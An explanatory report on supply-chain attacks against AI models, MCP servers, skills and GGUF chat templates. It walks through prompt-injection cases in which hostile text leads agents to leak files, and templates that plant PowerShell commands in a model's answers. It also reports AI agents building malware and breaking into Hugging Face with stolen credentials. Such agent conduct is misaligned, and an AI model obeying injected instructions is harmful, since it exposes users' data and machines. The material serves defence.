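# Supply-chain attacks on AI models, plug-ins and MCP servers, and the handling of untrusted input

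## How AI systems fetch models and tools, and where untrusted text gets in

In a software supply-chain attack, the attacker alters something that many people already choose to install, such as a library, an update or a build tool, and their own computers fetch the altered copy. Besides ordinary program packages, an AI application may download models, connect to servers that offer it tools, and load written instructions. Much of this material enters a language model's input as text. An attacker who controls one of these components can therefore supply hostile code, hostile text that the model follows, or both.

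The most exposed systems are agents. An agent is a program that runs a language model in a loop. The model receives text and produces text that names an action, the program carries out the action, and the result goes back to the model as more text. A coding agent runs on a developer's machine, where it can usually read and edit files and run commands. Before its first action, it has already looked up several names, including those of a model and a package that contains a tool server, and loaded the files or opened the connections they refer to. A developer may have inspected what a name refers to, but the agent looks the name up again later, when it may refer to something different.

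### From a model's name to its files

If the agent runs an openly published model on the developer's own hardware, it will probably fetch the model from Hugging Face, a company that runs the best-known registry of models. A registry is a public catalogue from which programs fetch models, packages, skills or tool servers by name. Each model on Hugging Face is a folder called a repository, and the version-control system Git records its history. Each recorded state is called a commit. Git computes an identifier for each commit, the commit hash, from the repository's content and history, so changed content gets a different hash.

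Hashes are long and hard to remember, so people mostly use labels. A branch is a label that moves forward with each new commit. By convention, the branch called main holds the newest state. A tag is a label, such as v1.2, that points to one version of the files, though the owner can usually move it to another.

If a download request doesn't specify a version, the program takes the latest one from the main branch by default, according to Hugging Face's *Download files from the Hub*. NVIDIA documents the same default for its own download helper. To get a different version, a developer sets the `revision` parameter to a branch, a tag or a commit hash. The library resolves a branch or tag to a commit hash and records the result in its local cache. Hugging Face's *Hub Python Library documentation* describes one cache folder that pairs each known revision with a commit hash, and another with a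 subfolder for every commit. The machine therefore has an exact record of what it received, even if the developer specified only a branch or tag, but the same branch or tag may return a different commit next time.

Suppose the owner of a repository called `acme/reader` tags a release v1.2 on Monday, and a developer downloads it, inspects the files and approves them. On Tuesday, somebody with write access commits an altered file and moves the tag to the new commit, while the developer's own code stays the same.

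| Request for `acme/reader` | Monday's files | Tuesday's files |
|---|---|---|
| No revision named | Newest commit, 3f9c… | Newest commit, b71e… |
| Tag v1.2 | Commit 3f9c… | Commit b71e… |
| Commit hash 3f9c…, in full | Commit 3f9c… | Commit 3f9c…, or an error if it has gone |

Pinning a component means naming one exact version, commit or hash instead of taking whatever is newest. If the owner can move tags, only the option in the last row of the table gives the developer the same files on Tuesday as on Monday. Hugging Face's *Hub Python Library documentation* requires the full-length hash, not the seven-character short form that Git users often write. Pinning only keeps the files the same, so if Monday's files were hostile, the developer would keep receiving hostile files.

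### From a launch command to a running program

Next the agent starts its tool servers. In the Model Context Protocol project's beginner's guide, which uses Anthropic's Claude Desktop application, the user pastes an entry into a configuration file. The entry contains the command `npx`, the flag `-y`, the package name `@modelcontextprotocol/server-filesystem` and a list of folders. The `npx` tool fetches a package from npm, the main registry for JavaScript, and runs it. The `-y` flag skips the prompt to confirm the installation. The entry doesn't specify a version, so a machine that has no copy yet downloads whatever release is current.

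The guide warns that the server runs with the permissions of the user's account and can do anything to files that the user could do by hand. That warning deserves more weight than the list of folders in the same entry. The host passes the list to the server as arguments, and the server's own code enforces it, so a tampered version could ignore it.

Some vendors explicitly use a changeable version tag in the launch command. Claris' *Claude Desktop* instructions for FileMaker database users launch a package as `mcp-remote@latest`. On npm, the `latest` tag normally points to the publisher's newest release. Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution*, which summarises a whitepaper by the vendor Noma Security, reports that a server set to `@latest` fetches new package versions each time the agent loads.

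Most packages require other packages, which often have requirements of their own. A package installed only because another package requires it is called a transitive dependency. Package authors commonly specify a range of acceptable versions, such as any release of version 2 from 2.1 onwards, and the installer picks the newest release that fits. A lock file removes this choice by listing every package a program needs, with exact versions and often hashes, so that repeated installations match. The one-line launch command doesn't use a lock file from the user. Adding a version number to the command fixes the server's version, but the installer can still pick newer versions of its dependencies.

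### How the Model Context Protocol works

The newly started program offers its tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. Anthropic introduced MCP in November 2024 and has since donated it to the Agentic AI Foundation, a body under the Linux Foundation, according to the Model Context Protocol blog. When the maintainers released the current version on 28 July 2026, the Model Context Protocol (2026) announcement reported nearly half a billion monthly downloads of the main software libraries. Downloads are a poor measure of the number of users, since one automated build system can generate thousands, but the standard is clearly in wide use.

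The protocol has three participants. The host is the AI application, and the server is the program that offers the tools. The host creates a separate client for each server, and that client maintains the connection. In an example from Model Context Protocol (2026), the code editor Visual Studio Code is the host, and it creates two clients when it connects to the filesystem server and a server from Sentry, an error-tracking service.

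An MCP server can run locally or remotely. The client launches a local server as a subprocess on the user's machine and exchanges messages with it over the program's standard input and output, an arrangement that Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) calls stdio. A remote server runs on its operator's machines, and the client reaches it over HTTP. Because a local server arrives as a package, the user can pin it to guard against changes after inspection. A remote server's operator can replace its code between two requests, and the user never receives that code and so has no file to hash.

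In the current version, each request is self-contained and includes the protocol version and the client's capabilities. The client may first ask what the server supports or go straight to a `tools/list` request. The server replies with a list of tool definitions, each containing a name, a description of the tool, and an input schema, which sets out the parameters the tool expects and can describe each one. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) gives the example of a tool named `get_weather`, which takes one parameter, `location`, described in the schema as a city name or zip code. Whoever controls the server controls all of this text. The reply also includes a hint about how long the client may reuse it, which is five minutes in the example.

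The host then combines the tool lists from all connected servers into one registry and makes it available to the model. The tool descriptions enter the model's context (all the text it receives as input) before it has called any tool, unless the host loads definitions gradually, as hosts with many servers can. The specification does not guarantee that tool names are unique across servers, so two servers may each offer a tool called `search`. It recommends that hosts add a prefix to tell them apart.

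When the user asks about the weather in New York, the model produces a call with the tool's name and a value for `location`. The host intercepts the call and routes it through the right client as a `tools/call` request. The server runs the tool, and the result, usually text, is added to the conversation. By design, the model then chooses whether to answer the user or call another tool. The specification strongly recommends ("SHOULD"), but does not require, that a human always be able to refuse a call.

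A server can also change its tools while it runs. In an example from the documentation of the Model Context Protocol library for Python, calling one tool, `enable_search`, adds a second tool, `search`. The specification allows the list of tools to vary over time and with the caller's credentials, but not from one connection to the next. A reviewer and a user with different accounts can therefore legitimately receive different lists.

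A server can notify a client when its tool list changes, but only if the client has asked for such notices. Under Model Context Protocol's *Subscriptions* (2026), the client opens a long-lived stream and names the kinds of notice it wants, and the server must not send any others. The notice doesn't include what changed, so the client has to send `tools/list` again and compare the results. Delivery is "best effort", and the maintainers advise clients to poll as well. Hosts also differ in how they handle the notice. In a forum post headed *MCP*, one user of the command-line version of Cursor, an AI code editor, reported that the program ignored it until the session restarted. A more basic limit is that the notice comes from the server, so a hostile operator can alter a tool's description without sending one, and the client will pick up the new text at its next routine listing.

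The Model Context Protocol isolates servers from one another. Its *Architecture* (2026) includes the design principle that a server should see neither the whole conversation nor the other servers; the host keeps the history and passes each server only what it needs. This isolation does not extend to text, because the descriptions and results of every server enter the model's context, where a sentence from one server can affect how the model uses another. A March post on tool annotations on the Model Context Protocol blog (2026) likewise concludes that, because users routinely combine tools from several servers, the risk belongs to the session rather than to any single server.

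### Skills and plug-ins

A skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads to learn a task. The agent opens a file, with no server or protocol required, and the text enters the model's context. Because a skill is supposed to direct the model, a hostile instruction in it is harder to recognise as out of place than one in a tool description, which is meant to describe what a tool does.

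Noma's whitepaper, as Help Net Security reports it, adds that a call to an MCP server leaves a record of the request and the response, whereas an observer can see a skill load but can only guess which later action it caused. Noma sells security products for agents and so has an interest in reporting such gaps, but this contrast follows from how the two mechanisms work. The whitepaper also says that replacing a component after a user has approved it, often called a rug pull, is harder with skills than with a server that follows `@latest`, because skills are usually static files that somebody must update by hand. This advantage disappears if something updates the skill folder automatically.

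A plug-in is an add-on to an AI application or a code editor. It may bundle skills, tool servers and code, and a user can accept all of them with one click.

### Instructions, data and the untrusted-input boundary

Conventional programs can keep commands separate from data. For example, a database can fix the structure of a query with a blank in it before receiving the value for the blank. If the value contains a command, the database treats it as text instead of running it.

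Language models have no second channel of this sort. A chat template, the small program shipped with a model that turns a conversation into the text the model receives, joins the operator's instructions, the user's request, the tool descriptions and the tool results into one sequence. Special markers show where each part begins and who supplied it, but the same network processes the markers and the text as a single input. Developers train models to give the operator's and the user's words precedence over text in tool results. This training helps, but it produces a tendency learned from examples, and an attacker can search for wording that the examples did not cover. Developers cannot simply train models to ignore every instruction in retrieved text, because users often want an agent to follow instructions written by a stranger, such as the set-up steps in a project's documentation.

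Prompt injection is text in a model's input that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions instead of the user's. Untrusted input is any content that someone other than the user or the operator can write, and it must therefore not have authority to direct actions. The untrusted-input boundary separates text that may direct what an agent does from text that may only inform it. Which side a text falls on depends on who could have written or altered it, regardless of the channel that delivered it or how official it looks there.

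Tool descriptions are untrusted whenever a third party controls the server, even though they appear in the model's input as if they were part of the application's own set-up. The MCP specification similarly requires clients to treat a tool's annotations, which are one part of its definition, as untrusted unless they trust the server.

Tool results need more care, because even a trustworthy server passes on text written by other people. A server for an issue tracker, for example, returns whatever strangers wrote in the issues. The Model Context Protocol specification advises clients to validate results before the model receives them, and it lets a server publish a schema for its output. In the weather example, the schema has numbers for the temperature and humidity and a string for the conditions. An attacker can't put a sentence in the number fields, but the string field accepts any text,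 so a result can match the schema and still contain an instruction. Error messages are another route for untrusted text, because the specification recommends passing them to the model so that it can correct its call.

Retrieved pages and records are the clearest example of untrusted input, and the attacks that Help Net Security lists from Noma's whitepaper show that malicious instructions can arrive in ordinary content. In ContextCrush, a developer asks Cursor for coding help, and the agent fetches documentation from a poisoned library. Hidden instructions direct the agent to read local files and copy them into a GitHub issue that the attacker controls. In ForcedLeak, instructions submitted through a web form for sales enquiries stayed in a customer record until an employee asked Salesforce's agent to process it. The agent then queried sensitive records and sent them out through an image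 URL. In DockerDash, the instructions were hidden in the metadata of a software image that Docker's assistant inspected. The article presents these as incidents but names no victims, so they are better evidence of how the attacks work than of how often they succeed.

People most easily overlook the model's own output as a source of untrusted text, because it comes from the model the operator chose and looks like the agent's own reasoning. If an agent summarises a hostile bug report, the summary may repeat the planted command, and the next step of the loop, or a second agent that receives the summary, will find the command there with no sign of where it came from. Notes that an agent saves for later sessions carry the same risk. Programs should therefore treat output that depends on untrusted text as untrusted too. A reader of the newsletter by Simon Willison, a developer who writes about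 prompt injection, drew from this the rule that once a session is tainted, the program should block any action that could send data out, or require a person's explicit approval. The March post from the Model Context Protocol project quotes this rule with interest.

### Harm by code and harm by text

A bad component can do damage in two ways. It can contain code that runs, or it can contain text that the model reads.

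Malicious code can do harm without going through the model. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes an attacker who puts a malicious start-up command into a client's configuration, or a malicious payload into the server itself. Either one executes with the client's privileges as soon as the host launches it. An earlier proposal to the Model Context Protocol project pointed out that clients with one-click installation could run embedded commands that no user had reviewed. Such clients must now show the exact command, without truncation, and obtain explicit approval. This is a real improvement against disguised commands but does little against a changed package, because a command such as `npx -y` followed by a familiar name doesn't show the user the files it will fetch.

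Malicious text can cause harm without a hostile program on the machine, by leading the agent to misuse legitimate tools with permissions that the user granted for good reasons. Whether a component can cause harm through its code or its text depends on where the code runs and which parts of the text reach the model.

| Component | Code on the user's machine | Text that reaches the model |
|---|---|---|
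| Model repository | If the loading program runs code from it | Whatever its chat template adds |
| Local MCP server | Yes, from launch | Tool descriptions, results, error messages |
| Remote MCP server | None by itself | Tool descriptions, results, error messages |
| Skill | If the agent runs its scripts | The instructions themselves |
| Retrieved page or record | None by itself | Its whole content |

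Text that runs no code by itself can still lead an agent that can run commands to download and start a program. According to the March post on annotations, a single injected instruction could make any agent with unrestrained shell access leak data, whether the shell tool came through MCP or was part of the host. Code can also introduce untrusted text, since a compromised local server can write whatever descriptions its author likes.

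The defences fall into the same two groups. Pins, hashes and lock files show whether a file is the one that somebody checked. Limits on an agent's tools, permissions and freedom to act without approval restrict what can happen if some of the text in its context is hostile. Noma recommends both but argues mainly for the limits, because no organisation can guarantee that every description and skill is clean.

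Verifying software and restricting what retrieved text can do address different attacks, so neither can replace the other. Pinning an issue-tracker server and its dependencies by hash, and verifying the hashes at every launch, prevents an attacker from swapping the program, but the server will still pass a hostile issue to the model word for word. A developer who never lets retrieved text choose an action will still run malicious code if they launch the server with `@latest` after an attacker has used the publisher's stolen password to upload a new version.

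## Model names on Hugging Face that passed to a new owner

In the `acme/reader` example, somebody with write access to the repository changed its files. An attacker with no access to the repository can sometimes get the same result by registering the publisher's name after the publisher has given it up. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, described this attack in 2025 and named it Model Namespace Reuse.

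Programs identify a model on Hugging Face by a two-part name, Author/ModelName, where Author is the user or organisation that published the model. When the owner deletes the account, the author name becomes available again. Anyone can then register it and create a model with the same ModelName. Code that uses the full name will then fetch the new owner's files.

### Two routes to a takeover

Unit 42 explains the attack with a fictional organisation, DentalAI, whose model toothfAIry finds cavities in dental images. Developers build the name `DentalAI/toothfAIry` into diagnostic tools and medical platforms.

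Suppose DentalAI deletes its account, which also removes its model, toothfAIry. Requests for the model now fail with a 404 "not found" error. An attacker then registers the name DentalAI and uploads an altered toothfAIry. Requests succeed again, and the tools that had stopped working load the attacker's model. The outage is a warning, but a developer who sees the error clear up by itself may blame a temporary fault at Hugging Face.

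A sale of the company can lead to the same result without an outage. Dentalligence buys DentalAI and moves the model to its own account as `Dentalligence/toothfAIry`. Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name to the new one (HTTP status 307), so existing tools keep working. The administrators then delete the empty DentalAI account, and the redirect continues. If an attacker later registers DentalAI and creates a toothfAIry repository there, that repository takes precedence over the redirect. Tools that use the old name then no longer receive the genuine model, although it is still online under its new name.

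| State of the name DentalAI | If DentalAI deleted the model with its account | If DentalAI transferred the model first |
|---|---|---|
| DentalAI holds it | Original files | Original files, by redirect after the transfer |
| Nobody holds it | Error 404 | Original files, by redirect |
| The attacker holds it | Attacker's files | Attacker's files |

A publisher can prevent the second kind of takeover by keeping the old account open after moving its models, since nobody else can register a name that is in use. The warning signs for a developer who depends on the model are that the old name redirects to a different author and the old author's page no longer exists.

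### Takeovers on Google's and Microsoft's platforms

Unit 42 tried the attack on two cloud services that let customers deploy Hugging Face models in a few steps. On Google's Vertex AI, the model catalogue puts a green tick beside each Hugging Face model that Google has verified as deployable. The tick did not show who now owned the model's name. Unit 42 checked whether the accounts that published these models still existed on Hugging Face and found several ticked models whose accounts were gone. The researchers registered one of the abandoned account names and uploaded their own model under the old identifier.

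This model contained a reverse shell, a program that connects out from the machine it runs on and lets someone run commands on that machine remotely. When Vertex AI deployed the model, the shell connected to the researchers' servers and gave them access to a container, an isolated environment that Google had dedicated to the deployment. The container had limited scope in the wider cloud.

The researchers repeated the test on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry with another abandoned name. They obtained the permissions of the Azure endpoint, the service that runs the deployed model. Unit 42 describes this as an initial access point into the customer's Azure environment. In either case, a real attacker's reach would depend on what the customer had allowed the endpoint to access. The researchers removed the backdoors from both repositories afterward.

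In both tests, a customer could have deployed the hostile model from a large cloud company's catalogue without visiting Hugging Face. Google's data-science site, Kaggle, also offers thousands of models from Hugging Face, and several had reusable names.

Unit 42 reported the problem to Google in February 2025. Google now scans its catalogue every day for orphaned models (those whose author's account no longer exists) and marks them "verification unsuccessful", which blocks their deployment on Vertex AI. Neither the study nor SecurityWeek's *AI Supply Chain Attack Method Demonstrated Against Google, Microsoft Products* mentions an equivalent change at Microsoft. With a daily scan, several hours can still pass between an account's deletion and the next check. The scan must look up the author as well as the model, because a request for a transferred model succeeds even when the old author's account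 no longer exists.

Google's scan does not protect developers who download directly from Hugging Face. To estimate how many of them were exposed, Unit 42 searched GitHub, the largest site for sharing program code, for projects that call Hugging Face's download functions. The researchers extracted the model names and checked whether each author's name was free to register. They found thousands of vulnerable projects, including several well-known ones. In some, a model under one of these names was the default, so users who never chose a model would still download it. The study reports no criminal takeover of any of the names.

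### Rules on reusing names

It is still unclear whether Hugging Face has stopped people from registering deleted names. Unit 42 discussed the problem with the company before publishing, and wrote then that the risk still existed. Until Hugging Face says it has fixed this, developers have good reason to assume that an author name can pass to a new owner.

Names also pass to new owners for legitimate reasons. In *Anyone know who as claimed the Debian organization on HF?*, Kastner (2025) asked fellow contributors to the Debian operating system whether the project controlled the Debian account on Hugging Face. He later reported that Hugging Face had transferred the name to the project. The transfer was presumably an improvement, but it means that the same author name can refer to two publishers in one year, with Hugging Face's approval.

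GitHub is stricter with at least some names. In *The repository tanuj1811 has been retired and cannot be reused*, Sharma asked for help after he had changed his GitHub username, changed it back, and found that he could not recreate a repository he had deleted, because GitHub had retired its name. Another user advised him to contact GitHub's support staff. A rule of this kind would prevent most of the takeovers that Unit 42 describes, but GitHub's rule also blocked the former owner. Hugging Face could reduce that inconvenience by letting staff restore a retired name to a former owner who can prove their identity, much as it settled the Debian case by hand.

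### Why a commit hash defeats the swap

Developers can prevent the swap without a change of rules by pinning the model to a full commit hash. An attacker who re-registers DentalAI creates a new repository with its own main branch, so a request for main, or one that doesn't specify a revision, gets the attacker's files. A tag is hardly safer, because the attacker can read public code to learn which tags people use, then create the same tags in the new repository.

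The attacker cannot attach the old commit hash to altered files, so a request for that hash fails because the new repository does not contain it. An attacker who had kept a copy of the original repository could upload it with its history intact and restore the old hash, but a request pinned to that hash would then return the original files.

The failed request is the safe outcome, but it stops the developer's tool from working. Somebody in a hurry might delete the pin to clear the error and then fetch the attacker's model. For sensitive systems, Unit 42 therefore recommends scanning the model, copying it to storage the organisation controls, and loading it from there. A later deletion or takeover on Hugging Face then does not affect the running system. Unit 42 also advises developers to search their code for model names, including in comments, documentation and default settings, where people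 tend to overlook them.

The pinned hash has to come from the genuine repository. A developer who first adds a pin after the takeover will pin the attacker's version, and an old pin is little use if another part of the program loads the same model without one.

### Custom code and the diffusers flaws

An attacker who controls a model's files does not always control the machine that loads them. Many repositories contain only settings and weights (the numbers a model learned in training), and a standard library supplies the program that uses them. Others include their own Python code, which Hugging Face's libraries are meant to refuse to run unless the developer sets the `trust_remote_code` option. This refusal gives some protection against a re-registered name, even without a pin.

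Zaban and Shani (2026), in *FaceHugger*, found several ways around the refusal in diffusers, Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, video and audio. The two researchers work at the security company Zafran, which puts the library's downloads at about seven million a month. The flaws arose from the order in which the library loaded a model:

1. It requested the configuration file, which states whether the model needs custom code.
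2. It checked this file and stopped with an error if the model needed custom code that the developer had not allowed.
3. It made a second request for the rest of the repository.
4. It read the configuration again, from the downloaded copy, and loaded any custom code that it found, without repeating the check.

If the developer had not named a revision, each request separately looked up the newest commit on the main branch. An attacker who could write to the repository might therefore change the configuration between the first request and the second. The check would pass on the harmless version, and the library would run code from the hostile one. This time-of-check to time-of-use flaw is listed as CVE-2026-45804 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

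In Zaban and Shani's local tests, the gap between the requests was about 0.3 seconds. An attacker couldn't practically time a change to hit that gap for one chosen victim, but could briefly change a popular repository, restore it, and repeat until some downloads fell into the gap. Suppose a repository has 100,000 first-time downloads a day, spread evenly. About 1.2 downloads start every second, so each change would catch an average of 0.35 downloads, or about one victim every three attempts. At 1,000 downloads a day, the attacker would need nearly 300 attempts. Users who already have all the files in their local cache are safe, because the library then makes no second request. Anyone who starts a download while the hostile version is in place gets an error from the check, so the attacker has a reason to restore the files quickly.

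NixOS's *CVE-2026-45804*, an entry in the Linux distribution's security tracker, rates the flaw's severity at 7.5 out of 10 and the attack's complexity as high. A simpler flaw, CVE-2026-44827, scored 8.8 and did not depend on timing. When the developer had not specified a custom pipeline (the code that coordinates the parts of a model), the loading step inserted Python's empty value, `None`, into a filename. It then looked for `None.py` in the repository and ran it if it existed. The check in step 2 did not build that filename, so it did not block the file. Red Hat's *Bug 2477491 (CVE-2026-44827)* (2026) lists version 0.37.0 of diffusers as affected.

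The GitHub user Vancir reported three more variants, which share the number CVE-2026-44513. In one, the developer loaded a model from one repository and a pipeline from another, and the library checked only the first repository for custom code. In the other two, the model was already in a local folder, so the library skipped the download step. OSV's *CVE-2026-44513*, a record in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, attributes all three to the fact that the check was part of the download function, so any route that bypassed the function also skipped the check.

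In version 0.38.0, Hugging Face fixed the flaws by moving the check to the point where the library loads custom code, so it applies regardless of how the code arrived or whether the configuration changed on the way. Zaban and Shani reported the first two flaws on 19 March 2026. They date the fixed version to 30 April, while Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* gives 1 May.

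Pinning a model to a full commit hash would have stopped only some of these attacks. Both requests would then return files from the same commit, so nobody could change the configuration between them. But a `None.py` file already in the pinned commit would still run. Pinning the library can also do harm, because a project whose lock file fixes diffusers at 0.37.0 will keep reinstalling the flawed version until somebody updates the file.

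Developers who allow custom code face a related problem in transformers, Hugging Face's library for text models. The library records the commit hash when it fetches the configuration, but some of its loading functions did not pass the hash to the function that fetches the code, so that function looked up the newest commit again. A publisher with a good reputation could briefly add hostile code and then remove it, and some users would run code that nobody had reviewed. The library prints a warning when it downloads a new version of a code file, but runs the file anyway. Zaban and Shani say that Hugging Face's security team has acknowledged the flaw, but do not name a version that fixes it.

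In November 2026, an attacker published models designed to get users to allow hostile code. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises an investigation by JFrog, a software security company. On 24 November, a new account uploaded `llama-3.2-1b-tuned`, a fake version of a well-known language model. Its configuration directed the loading library to the attacker's Python files, which ran if the user had set `trust_remote_code`. The code collected passwords and access keys from the machine and saved them to a Hugging Face repository that the attacker controlled. This traffic would have looked much like ordinary use of the site to a network monitor.

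JFrog concluded with high confidence that ARTEX, an AI agent for offensive security work, had built, uploaded and tested the model. Nobody has identified the person directing the agent. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the agent tested the code on its own machine and published its API key and database password. Five hours later, the same account, under a different username, uploaded a second model, `mistral-7b-utterance`, which had no weights. Scanners that look for hostile code inside weight files had nothing to inspect, and Hugging Face showed no warning.

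Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the attacker's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim. ThreatRoundup advises users to read a model's Python files before allowing them to run, and to pin the commit. The review has to come before pinning because these models were malicious from the first commit. The username change also shows that an author's name on Hugging Face does not reliably indicate the account's history.

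### Popularity as a trust signal

Few people read every file in a repository, and many judge it by its download count or its place in a list of popular models. In May 2026 an attacker exploited this habit with a copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text. OpenAI had released the original in April as `openai/privacy-filter`. The attacker's copy was named `Open-OSS/privacy-filter`, so the attack relied on users overlooking the first half of the identifier and did not require taking over OpenAI's name.

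HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the copy's description was almost identical to OpenAI's and linked to OpenAI's documentation. The main difference was an instruction to download the repository and run a start-up script. The script printed fake training output, then fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and ran it in a hidden window. On Windows, this installed a program that stole browser passwords, login cookies, cryptocurrency wallets and other data. On Linux and macOS, the command failed without any message.

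Pinning a commit keeps its files from changing but not what those files download when they run, so it would not have stopped the attacker from changing what this script did. The script got its command from another website, where the attacker could replace it at any time without touching the repository.

The repository topped Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer judged these numbers "almost certainly artificially inflated". Of the accounts that liked the repository, 504 had names made of a first name, a last name and three digits, and 153 had names made of an adjective, a noun and four digits. Only 10 fitted neither pattern. Some of the suspicious accounts also followed the user `anthfu`, who had uploaded six repositories on 24 April with a nearly identical script that fetched its command from the same address.

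The naming patterns alone would only suggest coordination, since many sites generate usernames for real people, but the link to a second set of malicious repositories makes it much more likely. The download count therefore cannot be used to estimate the number of victims, and HiddenLayer does not give an estimate. HiddenLayer and The Hacker News (2026) both interpret the inflated count as an attempt to make the repository look legitimate.

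Popularity was not a reliable sign of safety here because the attacker could apparently fake it in less than a day. Genuine popularity also makes a repository a better target, since a brief change to its files is more likely to reach someone when more people download the model. A link from the publisher's own website to the exact Author/ModelName is better evidence, because the attacker would have to alter that website to forge it. But an old link can remain after the account it points to is gone, and it then leads to whoever has since registered the name.

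### The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026

All of these precautions assume that Hugging Face delivers the files its publishers uploaded. In July 2026, intruders got into part of the company's own systems. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they started with a malicious dataset, which exploited two weaknesses in the software that processes uploaded data. A dataset loader could run code from the repository, and the software executed text in a configuration file as a template. The intruders then stole credentials and reached several internal clusters of machines over a weekend.

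An autonomous system of AI agents carried out the attack, and OpenAI later attributed it to its own models, which it had been testing with reduced safeguards. Those credentials might have let an intruder write to the registry's storage and alter a model under its genuine name, without waiting for the publisher to abandon that name.

Hugging Face found no evidence that anyone had tampered with public models, datasets or hosted applications, and verified that its published packages and container images were clean. It has also closed the two routes the dataset used. According to the security software company Elastic, Hugging Face later found that the only customer content the intruders accessed was in five datasets, which held solutions to cybersecurity exercises.

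These findings are reassuring about the files that people downloaded in July, though they rest mainly on the company's own investigation. Dubach adds in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the absence of an unauthorised package does not prove that the intruders lacked the access to publish one. An intruder who controlled the download servers could send altered files in response to a request for the correct commit hash. The user would notice only if their own program recomputed the hash from the files, or checked a signature made with a key that the registry does not hold.

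## Model files with altered chat templates

If the publisher of a model file is the attacker, the file can match the publisher's hash and still be malicious. The malicious part may be a few lines in the chat template, which assembles the text the model receives. Attackers used this method on Hugging Face in November 2026, sixteen months after the security company Pillar Security described it.

### Inside a GGUF file

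Companies that release open models usually publish the weights at full precision, which makes the files too large for many personal computers. Volunteers shrink them by quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits, and upload the smaller copies, mostly in the GGUF format. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues counted more than 1.8 million GGUF files in about 180,000 repositories on Hugging Face in April 2026 (*Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, 2026). Anyone who downloads a volunteer's copy has to trust the volunteer as well as the company that trained the model.

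A GGUF file begins with a header, which identifies the format and gives the number of entries that follow. The metadata comes next, as a series of named values that includes the chat template. The weights fill the rest of the file, in blocks called tensors. As amaljithkuttamath explains in *What's Actually Inside a GGUF File?*, a list before the weights gives each tensor's position. A program that loads the model reads the tensors at those positions and ignores anything after the last one, so an attacker can append data without affecting the model.

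Safetensors, another common format, keeps the weights and the settings in separate files. NobodyWho's *What's in a GGUF, besides the weights* praises GGUF for putting everything in one file. This is convenient, but it also means that a user who downloads the weights gets the chat template too, whether or not anyone has reviewed it.

Templates in GGUF files use Jinja2, a language with conditions, loops and operations on text. Each time the user sends a message, the application passes the conversation to the inference engine, the program that runs the model. The engine applies the template and gives the resulting text to the model. A simple template loops over the messages and puts a marker before each one to show who wrote it. Others also use conditions to format tool definitions or switch a reasoning mode on and off, so a condition in a template is not suspicious in itself.

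Security researchers first worried that a template could harm the computer running the model. In 2024 Patrick Peng found that llama-cpp-python, a library for running GGUF models, executed templates without a sandbox (a restricted environment), so a hostile template could run any code. A survey of public GGUF files listed on Ecosyste.ms looked for such templates, and Palo Alto Networks' *PAIT GGUF 101*, a rule for a model scanner, addresses the same danger. A sandbox stops this code but doesn't stop a template from adding a sentence to the model's input, because adding text is a template's normal function.

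### The models that malspark found

The security researcher Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026. The scan examined 572,184 chat templates and found five malicious models from two accounts. Users had downloaded the models 2,428 times. The site malspark published the results on 27 November, and ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) describes them in detail.

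An account called Mir2k had created 14 repositories, 12 of them empty and named after models expected soon. The other two contained "uncensored" models, altered to refuse fewer requests. Each model file had a Windows program appended after the last tensor. In one file, the attacker had compressed the program, which hid the byte pattern that scanners look for. The chat templates were clean, so the models answered normally and nothing started the program.

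On 26 November the attacker replaced both templates with versions that added a system message in French. It told the model to begin every answer with a command for PowerShell, a command-line tool in Windows. If the user pasted the command into PowerShell, it copied the hidden program out of the model file and started it. Later that day the attacker replaced the templates again, and the new command searched the user's whole profile for the largest GGUF file instead of reading from a fixed path in the Downloads folder.

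| Time of download | Hidden program | Chat template | What the user got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 26 November | Present | Clean | Normal answers, and nothing to start the program |
| 26 November, after the first replacement | Present | Hostile | A command that worked only if the file was at the expected path |
| After the second replacement | Present | Hostile | A command that searched the user's profile |

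The hidden program, called ollie, could steal saved browser passwords, record keystrokes, take pictures through the webcam and mine cryptocurrency while the computer was idle. The early files also contained the complete program, and the later command could have extracted it from one of them. A Hong Kong press report, 黃's *免費本地AI藏致命木馬*, describes the early files as entirely clean, but ThreatRoundup and HeadTopics' *Hugging Faceで配布されている「無検閲モデル」にマルウェアが仕込まれていたという報告*, a summary of Japanese coverage, contradict this. Given the disagreement, deleting an early copy is safer than keeping it.

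The reports also give different upload dates. HeadTopics says the first model was uploaded on 14 November and the second two days later, while ThreatRoundup says the account created its repositories on 22 November. The attacker therefore collected downloads for between four and twelve days before adding the command. A developer who inspected the template during that time and pinned the commit would have avoided the hostile template, but every new installation would still have included the hidden program.

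The other account, timdedid, published three identical copies of a small Qwen model with no program inside. Their chat template targeted coding agents. Whenever the user's message contained "What is", the template added a fake system directive instructing the agent to use its PowerShell tool to download a script from a compromised website and run it in a hidden window. Düzgün could not recover the script, so its purpose is unknown. Neither account's attack needed the user to run a script supplied alongside the model, unlike the fake Privacy Filter of May 2026.

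The 2,428 figure is a count of downloads, not victims, although malspark's headline used that word. *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026), a Russian press report, points out that chatting with a Mir2k model was not enough to infect anyone, because the user had to run the command. The total also combines early and late downloads. 黃 reports that it had risen to 2,807 by 29 November, by which time Hugging Face had removed all five repositories. The extra 379 downloads came after the templates had become malicious, though some may have been by researchers collecting samples.

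None of these press reports describes a separate examination of the files, so the evidence for the technical details comes from malspark alone. Hugging Face's removal of the models is consistent with the findings but doesn't confirm each of them. But malspark published detection rules, and ThreatRoundup gives the hidden program's hash, so anyone who kept a copy of the files can check it against these.

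### A template that waits for a phrase

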